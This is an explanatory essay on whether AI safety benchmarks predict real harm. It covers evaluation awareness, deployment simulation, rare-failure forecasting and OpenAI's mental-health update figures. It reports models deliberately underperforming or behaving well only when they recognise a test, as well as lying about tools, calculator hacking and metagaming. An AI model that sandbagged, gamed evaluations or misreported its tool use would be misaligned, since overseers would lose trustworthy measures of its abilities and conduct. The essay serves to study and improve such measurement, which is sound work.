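Even if a test resembles real use, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models can deliberately underperform or refuse during public evaluations, which would hide dangerous abilities until after release. A model could also behave unusually well when it recognises a test of its honesty or obedience. After safety training, a model might then fail fewer tests only because it has become better at recognising them.

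Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and never mistakes real use for a test. Its failure rate in deployment then equals its failure rate on the tests it doesn't recognise. The table gives three hypothetical results of safety training, all with the same measured failure rate.

| | Tests recognised | Failure rate when not recognised | Measured failure rate | Real reduction |
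|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 20% | 18% | – |
| Only recognition changes | 90% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Both change | 80% | 10% | 2% | 50% |
| Only behaviour changes | 10% | 2.2% | 2% | 89% |

In each case, the developer could report that training cut failures by 89%. Readers can't tell from the measured rate alone whether the safeguard works in real use or does nothing.

Many models write out their reasoning, so researchers can search it for remarks about being tested and compare only the scenarios in which the model showed no sign of recognising a test. But a model may recognise a test without writing this down. The remaining scenarios may also be unrepresentative. If training teaches a model to recognise the most tempting scenarios as tests, the comparison excludes those scenarios, and the failure rate among the rest falls even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

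It is better to vary only whether the model believes it is being tested. Researchers could run each scenario twice, once with details that suggest a test and once with details that suggest real use, and compare failure rates before and after training in both versions. If the improvement is much smaller in the realistic version, the model's ability to recognise tests probably explains some of the improvement in the other version. This method works only if the realistic version is convincing. Comparing test results with behaviour in actual use is the most direct check, but developers can do that only after release and only for failures they can detect.

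### What a validation study would need

To validate an AI benchmark the way medicine validates a surrogate, researchers would need to measure how each of a set of safeguards, including some that failed, affected both the benchmark and real harm. None of the studies above provides those measurements. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks with other benchmarks, and the two randomised trials compared people with and without a model, so they didn't measure the effect of a safeguard.

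Comparing models can't show whether a benchmark predicts the effect of a safeguard. Even if models with low scores on a jailbreak benchmark cause more harm, a filter trained to recognise the benchmark's prompts would improve the score without protecting anyone from new attacks. Surrogate measures in medicine can fail in the same way, as pathological complete response did in breast cancer. Prentice's main condition for a valid surrogate would require two systems with the same benchmark score to cause the same harm, whether or not one of them had the filter.

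A validation study looks feasible for common harms. Researchers could repeat the Oxford experiment with several safeguards, randomly assign people to use a model with or without each one, and compare each safeguard's effect on people's decisions with its effect on a benchmark. Even in medicine, only 5% of studies evaluating language models for health care used real patient data, according to a review described in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*

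Rare harms require far larger studies. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 leads to a serious injury and a safeguard halves this rate. A trial would need about 4.7 million conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest developers have enough traffic, but they can't see most injuries, so somebody would also have to find out which users were injured. Researchers can't run such a trial for attacks with biological weapons, so even a careful experiment like Hong's has to use a safer task as a proxy.

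Vaccaro and colleagues propose validating such safer tasks by checking how well they predict performance on other, similar tasks. They suggest that an R² above 0.25, for example, would be sufficient. This is a loose standard, since it could leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers would also still have to assume that a task that predicts performance on similar tasks predicts performance on the dangerous one.

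Judging whether a test tracks harm is harder in AI safety than in most of medicine because attackers change their methods to get around defenses, as they do with phishing emails. Nothing comparable happens when a drug makes bones denser. Because attackers adapt, a benchmark that once predicted harm well could stop doing so after developers train against it.

Frontier models also advance from week to week, while large studies with human participants can take months, as Vaccaro and colleagues note. They suggest using a regression to predict from benchmark scores how much a new model would help people, and running new human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. This is a sensible way to save time, but the regression needs results from many models. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which they describe as the largest public randomised trial of its kind, adds only one group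 of models. Older results may also stop applying to newer models, as older results in colorectal cancer stopped applying to newer treatments.

### Tests for finding flaws and ranking models

Designers of hard tests can reasonably reply that their tests are meant to find flaws, not to predict harm. They select prompts that current models get wrong, because a test that every model passes doesn't show developers what to fix. A flaw found this way, as in red teaming, can be worth fixing even if it would rarely appear in ordinary use.

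The same defence works less well for ranking. A ranking doesn't need accurate rates, but it must place safer models higher, and different tests can produce different orders. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks for AI agents. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, InjecAgent tests whether it obeys hidden instructions, and R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are safe. The table shows the top model on each benchmark and the model with the lowest AgentHarm score. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The R-Judge score is the share of harmless records the model correctly identified.

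| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

A buyer who looked only at AgentHarm would choose Llama-3.1-8B, which was among the worst at resisting hidden instructions and called almost every harmless record unsafe. Its high AgentHarm score may partly reflect low ability, because an agent that tries to do something harmful and fails also scores as safe. Low ability can't be the whole explanation, since Mixtral-8x22B did almost as badly as Llama on a difficult science test but scored only 0.24 on AgentHarm.

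The choice of metric can also make a ranking misleading. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. It gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

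Wang and colleagues accept that the benchmarks disagree, because the benchmarks measure different behaviours, but they object to using one as a substitute for another. They also compared the scores with outside measures and found the strongest link between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test (0.72, after adjusting for general knowledge). Both tests are meant to measure compliance with harmful requests, so the link is good evidence that AgentHarm does measure it, but the jailbreak test is itself only a proxy for harm.

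Ranking two versions of one model on a single test is easier to defend, provided the developer names the behaviour and checks for side effects such as over-refusal. The developer can then say that the new version gave in to fewer of the attacks in the test. To say that it will cause 40% less harm, the developer would need evidence of how much harm changes for a given change in the score.

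## Estimate the failure rate in real use

To judge how much a safeguard matters, a developer has to know how often the failure happens in ordinary use, and the failure rate on a test set doesn't measure this. Before release, the developer can estimate it by combining test results with data on what users ask for, or by running the new model on conversations that users had with an older one. Very rare failures may not appear with either method, so estimating their frequency takes a further calculation.

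### Multiply the failure rate by the prevalence

The simplest estimate multiplies a model's failure rate on one category of request by that category's prevalence, the share of real requests that fall into it. Yu and colleagues give a version for tests that record refusals:

frequency in use = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations. In their main table, they mistakenly swapped the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content. As printed, a failure rate of 19.4% times a prevalence of 0.79% gives 1.15%, but the product is 0.15%. Their appendix has the results under the right headings. Here is the corrected table.

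| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

In the benchmark, the model fails about 9 times as often on sexual content as on self-harm, but in real use the estimated ratio is about 1,000 to 1. Failures on violence also appear ten times as common as failures on sexual content in the uncorrected table, when the reverse is true.

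Prevalence can also change how effective a safeguard looks. Suppose a safeguard cuts failures by 90% on self-harm, hate and violence, but by only 10% on sexual content. On a test with equal numbers of prompts from each category, the overall failure rate falls from 10.4% to 4.9%, a 53% reduction. When the categories are weighted by prevalence, failures fall from 1,278 to 1,048 per 100,000 requests, an 18% reduction. Neither percentage accounts for severity.

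The formula assumes that a model fails on real requests in a category as often as on the test prompts. This is doubtful here because AIR 2024 takes its categories from regulations and company policies, while WildChat's 5.93% probably includes messages about sex that a model can properly answer. If only a tenth of the messages in that 5.93% broke a rule, the estimate of 1,150 would fall to about 115.

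The estimate also leaves out failures on the other 93% of requests. If the model failed on one in 10,000 of those, that would add about 9 failures per 100,000 requests, more than self-harm and hate requests add combined. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and don't claim the estimate is precise. They use it to show that even rough prevalences can change how people interpret a benchmark result.

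### Replay real conversations with the new model

A developer with access to real traffic doesn't need to estimate prevalence separately. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model on conversations that users had with its predecessor. The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
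2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count how many replies it flags. The flagged share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

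A random sample of user requests contains each kind about as often as users send it, including kinds that no benchmark designer would have thought of. If 20 of 200,000 simulated replies contain harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000 turns. The 95% interval from sampling error alone is about 6 to 15 per 100,000, and for rarer misbehaviour the interval is wider relative to the estimate.

The simulation normally stops after one reply, although a real user would react to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

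### How good the forecasts were

The main test used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They covered four releases (the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), so there were three model changes to forecast. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, with GPT-5 as the grader. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

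They first compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Nine categories had such a test, so there were 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these (92%), and the challenging prompts did in 7 (54%).

Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model failed on any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, and the researchers counted this as wrong. This is partly fair, because a test with no failures can't be used to predict a change. But without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 times out of 10, a much smaller difference. For the 14 changes smaller than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging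 prompts 9 times.

The simulation also forecasts rates, which the challenging prompts can't do directly. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
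| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and release, mostly because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

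The simulation did not beat this "no change" forecast in a comparison the researchers had registered before looking at the outcomes. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were right, so errors on common misbehaviours count most. Without the category for fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average.

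The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know before release which categories will change, and selecting them afterwards is unfair to a forecast of no change. Still, the simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, and a developer who assumed no change would have missed this.

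The simulation also beat rates predicted from the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but this result depends on changes Williams and colleagues made after registering their first forecasts. With those forecasts, registered before GPT-5.4's release, the simulation's advantage was not significant (p = 0.13). The team then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, before any of them had looked at the outcomes. These won in 8 of 9 categories (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected an error that had made the competing forecasts too weak, which reduced the count to 6. They report all three versions.

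### Why one forecast was wrong by a factor of 21

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. It predicted a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled.

There are two obvious ways for a simulation to go wrong. Users may have different conversations with the new model from those they had with the old one, or the simulated environment may differ from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on its own conversations. This rerun used the same model and the same conversations as real use, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the environment. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

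forecast / observed = (forecast / rerun) × (rerun / observed).

The first ratio measures the effect of the different conversations, and the second measures the effect of the environment. If one is above 1 and the other is below 1, the two effects partly cancel.

The environment was the main cause of the calculator hacking error and most of the other large errors. If it had matched the real product perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the problem arose because they generated replies with different software from the production system. They say they have since fixed this, but only a new set of forecasts can show whether the fix works.

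Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the audit step. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues audited simulated GPT-5.1 conversations after the model's release, but the same audit would have found the behaviour before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

Matching the environment is harder for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. A developer can't let an untested model act on live systems to find out whether it would damage them. OpenAI therefore used a second model to imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. The second model could look up the original session, past tool responses, the code as it stood at the time, and read-only versions of network services.

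A third model, GPT-5.4, then saw one real and one simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all of that information, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. A more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

### Test recognition

Real conversations also reduce evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and they searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about a safety test and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone will check or score its work.

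| Setting | Classified as a test | Remarks about a safety test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Capability tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

Scheming here means secretly working against the developer's intentions, and reward hacking means cheating to get a good score. The simulation's rates are close to those in real use on all three measures, while nearly every traditional test is easy to recognise as a test.

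The separate copy recognised 99.9% of runs on a mathematics competition as tests, but GPT-5.2's own reasoning showed metagaming in only 1.5% of them, so a high figure in the first column doesn't mean that a model always has the test in mind. The copy relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. This also explains many of its false alarms in real use, where people bring homework or try out the model's abilities.

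### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 conversations. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. They were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

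WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, when people used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so some loss of accuracy is unsurprising. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, and several kinds of dishonesty are hard to detect without it. For those categories, the average error was 3.1-fold when the grader couldn't see the reasoning and 2.5-fold when it could, but the difference was not statistically significant.

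An outside auditor could use such forecasts to tell common misbehaviours from rare ones. The forecasts are too imprecise to confirm that a safeguard cut failures by 40%, because if a forecast is off by a factor of 2.44, the true rate could be 59% below it or 144% above it. The researchers also warn that WildChat may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models, because it consists of ChatGPT conversations.

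### Estimate the effect of a safeguard

A developer can also use deployment simulation to test a safeguard, by generating one reply to each sampled message with the safeguard and one without it, using the same model. Both sets of replies answer the same messages, so the difference between their failure rates estimates the absolute reduction in the failure rate in real use.

This comparison separates a safeguard's effect from other changes over time, which measuring real traffic before and after the safeguard goes live does not. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from updates to the model's instructions, but changes in what users ask could also produce it. A developer who switched on a filter just before the rate fell for one of these reasons could wrongly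 credit the filter.

An error in the simulated environment matters less if it affects both conditions in the same proportion. The simulation gave harassment rates of 37.6 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, well below the real rates of 56.0 and 63.4. The simulated rate fell by 3% between the two models, and applying that change to the real GPT-5.2 rate gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. Medical reviewers similarly apply a relative effect from trials to the baseline risk of a particular group.

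The adjustment doesn't reliably improve the forecasts, though. Of the nine categories with published figures for both models, it moves four forecasts closer to the real rate and four further away. For non-violent wrongdoing, it changes the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, when the real rate was 11.4.

### Gaps in the simulation

OpenAI's forecasts don't cover all of its traffic. The sample included only users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all API traffic. If misbehaviour is more common in any of these, the forecast for the whole service is too low.

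The simulation is also a poor guide to deliberate attacks. The sample may include people who tried to get harmful answers from the old model, but they wrote their messages in response to that model's replies. If the new model refused, an attacker would change tactics, but the simulation stops before this can happen. Estimating how often attacks succeed still requires adaptive tests.

The follow-up after release can't reveal the graders' mistakes, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the observed rate. If they miss half of all fabricated facts, both figures will be half what they should be and may still agree. If they wrongly flag one harmless reply in 10,000, they would add about 10 false cases per 100,000 turns, several times the rate observed for extremism.

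New kinds of misbehaviour can go unnoticed if they are rare enough. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit of real traffic would find any new kind that appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 conversations. They calculated that a behaviour would almost always appear that often if it occurred in at least 0.00286% of conversations, or about 3 per 100,000. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 contains 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than 10 is 0.5%. They set that chance at 0.5% so that, with up to ten new kinds at once, the total chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%.

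The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic. This is evidence against any new misbehaviour more common than about 3 per 100,000, provided that the audit catches whatever appears ten times. It is weak evidence against rarer misbehaviour. For example, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing at all in a sample of a million.

### Sample the risky messages more heavily

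Williams and colleagues suggest looking for rare failures by oversampling conversations in which they are more likely, then correcting for the oversampling. The correction uses the same prevalence formula as before, with real messages instead of benchmark prompts. Suppose a classifier puts one message in 1,000 into a risky group. The developer tests 100,000 messages from this group and finds 20 failures, a rate of 0.02%. Multiplying this rate by the group's share of traffic gives 2 failures from the group per 10 million messages overall. A random sample would need about 100 million messages to contain 20 failures from the group.

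Most of the uncertainty can still come from the remaining 99.9% of messages. If the developer tests 100,000 of them and finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate is about 3 per 100,000, or 300 per 10 million, which is 150 times the estimate for the risky group. The method therefore saves work only if the developer has good reason to think the classifier finds nearly all the messages on which the model might fail.

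### Extrapolate from near failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the risk of failures that never occurred in the test. A model's replies vary between attempts, so a prompt that produced a refusal may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Two models can both pass a test with no failures even though one came much closer to failing. Near misses can therefore help forecast failures, as they do for road crashes.

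Call a prompt's chance of producing the failure *p*. Most prompts have a tiny *p*, and much of the risk often comes from the few with the highest values. A larger deployment includes more prompts, so its worst prompt is usually worse. To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues first convert *p* to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).

The score rises with *p*. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ falls along a straight line:

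ln(share above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, with *a* negative.

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, set the share to 1/*n*. The left side becomes −ln *n*, so

ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*.

Converting the score back to a probability gives

−ln *p* = e^(*b*/*a*) × *n*^(1/*a*).

Since *a* is negative, −ln *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold, which means that *p* rises.

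In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in 100 million (10^−8) chance of producing the failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1 million (10^−6) chance. The exponent therefore shrank by a quarter when *n* grew tenfold, which corresponds to *a* = −8 and *b* = −27.9. If the pattern continues, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in *n*.

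| Worst prompt in | Exponent | Chance of failure per attempt | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | −6 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 10,000 | −4.5 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −3.4 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −2.5 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

Small measurement errors grow quickly in such a forecast. If the worst prompt in 1,000 had a chance of 1 in 2.5 million instead of 1 in 1 million, the forecast for the worst in 100,000 would be 1 in 12,500 instead of 1 in 2,400.

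The chance of at least one failure can be much higher than the chance of failure on the worst prompt, because small risks add up across prompts, as they do over repeated attacks. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure and get one reply each, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model with its safety training removed wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Measuring very small probabilities by repeated attempts would take far too long, so in most experiments the researchers chose one harmful answer and calculated the tested model's probability of writing exactly that text. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this with two Claude models from 2024, each before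 and after its safety training.

About 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a model too early.

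An error this large would hide most of the differences developers want to report. A safeguard that cut the true risk by 90% would reduce it by a factor of ten, and many of the forecasts were off by at least that much. The method is more useful as a warning that a failure absent from 1,000 test prompts will probably appear among 100,000 real ones.

The forecast also requires test prompts that resemble those the model will face after release. The experiment ensured this by drawing the test and deployment prompts from the same source. The researchers also assumed that attackers don't adapt. If real attackers find a new kind of prompt, a line fitted to the old kind can't predict how often it will work. The chance that a model writes one particular text also may not rise and fall with the chance that it gives useful instructions, since it can phrase the same instructions in many ways.

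## Turn a failure rate into numbers of people affected

To estimate how many people a failure reaches, multiply the number of users by the share of them in the risky situation, and then by the share of those people who get a bad reply:

people affected = users × prevalence × failure rate.

A safeguard's relative reduction only tells readers how much the last factor changed, not its starting value.

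OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI train the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional help. The headline claim is that replies that fell short of the desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common. The paper gives prevalences for three kinds of distress and three measures of improvement for each, but not the failure rate in real use before the update.

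### Three measurements of one update

The last column of the table is calculated from the compliance scores. Emotional reliance here means an attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

| Category | Fall in failing replies, real traffic | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians | Compliance on a hard test | Fall in failures on that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
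| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% | 94% |

The real-traffic figures compare the new model with the version of GPT-5 from 15 August. A reply counts as failing if it doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's written guides to good and bad behaviour. OpenAI credits the 65% fall in the failure rate for suicide and self-harm to both the new model and other safeguards introduced around the same time.

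The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on 677, 630 and 507 replies in the three categories. The hard test again used the August version of GPT-5 as its baseline. An automated grader scored more than 1,000 conversations per category, which OpenAI had selected because they were likely to produce bad replies.

Because of these differences, the figures can't be combined. If the clinicians and the automated grader had measured the same thing for psychosis and mania, the new model's 8% failure rate would be 39% below GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o would have failed 13% of the time. Its successor, GPT-5, would then have failed 73% of the time in August, which is hard to believe. In addition, clinicians saw the largest improvement on suicide and self-harm, where the hard test showed the smallest.

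The way OpenAI chose the hard test may exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing models gave poor replies (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). If two equally good models each fail independently on a random 10% of conversations, a test made up only of the old model's failures would give the old model a 100% failure rate and the new one 10%. Failures would appear to fall by 90% even though the new model is no better. OpenAI doesn't specify how many of the cases came from the August model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

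Disagreement among the clinicians could have the opposite effect. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If they sometimes marked good replies as undesired, the measured relative reduction would be smaller than the true one, as it is when an automated grader produces false positives.

The hard test also gave different results when OpenAI ran it again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published 16 days after the first results, contains new scores for the same two versions of GPT-5. The table gives their failure rates, with the relative reduction in brackets.

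| Test | Published in October | Published in November |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% to 7.4% (90%) | 74.9% to 5.6% (93%) |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% to 2.4% (95%) | 31.2% to 1.4% (96%) |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% to 6.7% (47%) | 10.7% to 10.7% (0%) |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% to 11.0% (44%) | 14.2% to 5.7% (60%) |

For emotional reliance, the relative reduction hardly changed, but the absolute reduction fell from 47 points to 30. For messages that express an intent to self-harm, the improvement disappeared.

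### From percentages to people

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied that number by OpenAI's prevalences to get the numbers of people below.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Messages per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
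| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 10 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 30 |

These are estimates of how many people show signs of distress while using ChatGPT, not how many it harmed. The three numbers can't be added together because one person can be in several categories, so the number of distinct people could be anywhere from 1.2 million to almost 3 million. Multiplying the weekly numbers by 52 wouldn't give a yearly figure, since many of the same people probably appear in more than one week. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

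The number of people the update spared from a failing reply is the number at risk times the baseline failure rate times the relative reduction. For suicide, that is 1.2 million × baseline × 65%. The baseline could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the result could be anywhere from zero to 780,000 people a week.

OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, so the August model's 23% failure rate on the hard test cannot reliably fill the gap. Using it would give about 179,000 people.

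### A calculation with assumed baselines

The baselines in this table are assumptions, used to show how much the answer depends on the missing number. Each figure is the number of people in the suicide category who receive a failing reply in a week, assuming the update cuts that number by 65% and use stays constant.

| Assumed baseline | Before, 800 million users | After, 800 million users | After, 1.2 billion users |
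|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,000 | 4,200 | 6,300 |
| 10% | 120,000 | 42,000 | 63,000 |
| 30% | 360,000 | 126,000 | 189,000 |

The last column matters because ChatGPT has grown, with more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026 according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). With a 10% baseline and the same prevalence, the number of people affected falls from 120,000 to 63,000, or by about 48% instead of 65%. The percentage is the same in every row because it depends only on growth and the relative reduction (1.5 × 0.35 = 0.525, so 52.5% of the original number remain). If use grew to about 2.3 billion people a week, growth would cancel the improvement.

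The 65% is still the right figure for the safeguard's effect. Without the update, 180,000 people a week would receive a failing reply at the larger size, so the update now spares 117,000 people a week instead of 78,000. The 48% measures how much less common the problem has become in society. That figure probably matters more to a public health official, and the 65% to a developer choosing between safeguards.

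The calculation assumes that new users resemble earlier ones, which may be wrong. Raicu cites an OpenAI statement that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, and prevalence and reply quality could both differ there. OpenAI has also replaced the October 2025 model several times, so the 63,000 figure is not an estimate for today's ChatGPT.

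It also treats the failure rate as a share of people, but OpenAI measured a share of replies. As with repeated attacks, the relative reduction is smaller when each person gets several replies. If each person gets ten independent replies a week, cutting the failure rate per reply from 10% to 3.5% lowers the share of people who get at least one failing reply from 65% to 30%, a reduction of 54%. If failures cluster in certain conversations, the reduction would be closer to the 65% reduction per reply.

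### Why the baseline is missing

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, criticised the published statistics in a New York Times essay, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, because OpenAI gave no historical comparisons to show whether the situation had improved. He asked for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data this way. Raicu quotes an earlier post in which Adler warned that AI companies are more likely to publish material that makes them look good.

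OpenAI did make one historical comparison, since the 65% is relative to August. But Adler is right that this isn't enough to tell whether fewer people receive bad replies. We would also need the failure rates themselves and prevalence figures for more than one date.

OpenAI cautions that because the conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the results substantially, and a detector that finds most of these conversations will also flag many harmless ones. It expects its prevalence estimates to change, perhaps materially, as its definitions, methods and users change, and warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

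These are good reasons to publish a range instead of a single number, but they don't fully explain why the baseline is missing, because calculating a 65% reduction requires estimates of the failure rates before and after the update. The best defence of leaving it out is that the ratio may be more reliable than either rate, since it stays correct if a detector misses the same share of failing replies both times. But OpenAI's researchers faced similar uncertainties in their work on deployment simulation and still published rates per 100,000 turns for harassment and other misbehaviour.

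### What OpenAI has published since

The documents OpenAI has published since then contain more test scores and relative improvements, but still no failure rate for these conversations in real use. The November 2025 system card came closest, reporting whether undesired replies became more or less common when OpenAI tried GPT-5.1 on a small share of real users before its full release. For mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant seemed slightly better than the October model, although OpenAI had low statistical confidence in this. On the hard test, GPT-5.1 Instant's failure rate was 11.7%, about twice the October model's 5.6%.

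A similar disagreement appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update on two models. Software posed as users in long conversations, and graders judged every reply. In the self-harm conversations, the share of replies that failed rose from 3.3% for the previous default model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found no increase in undesirable replies in its online experiments, and said it would investigate the difference.

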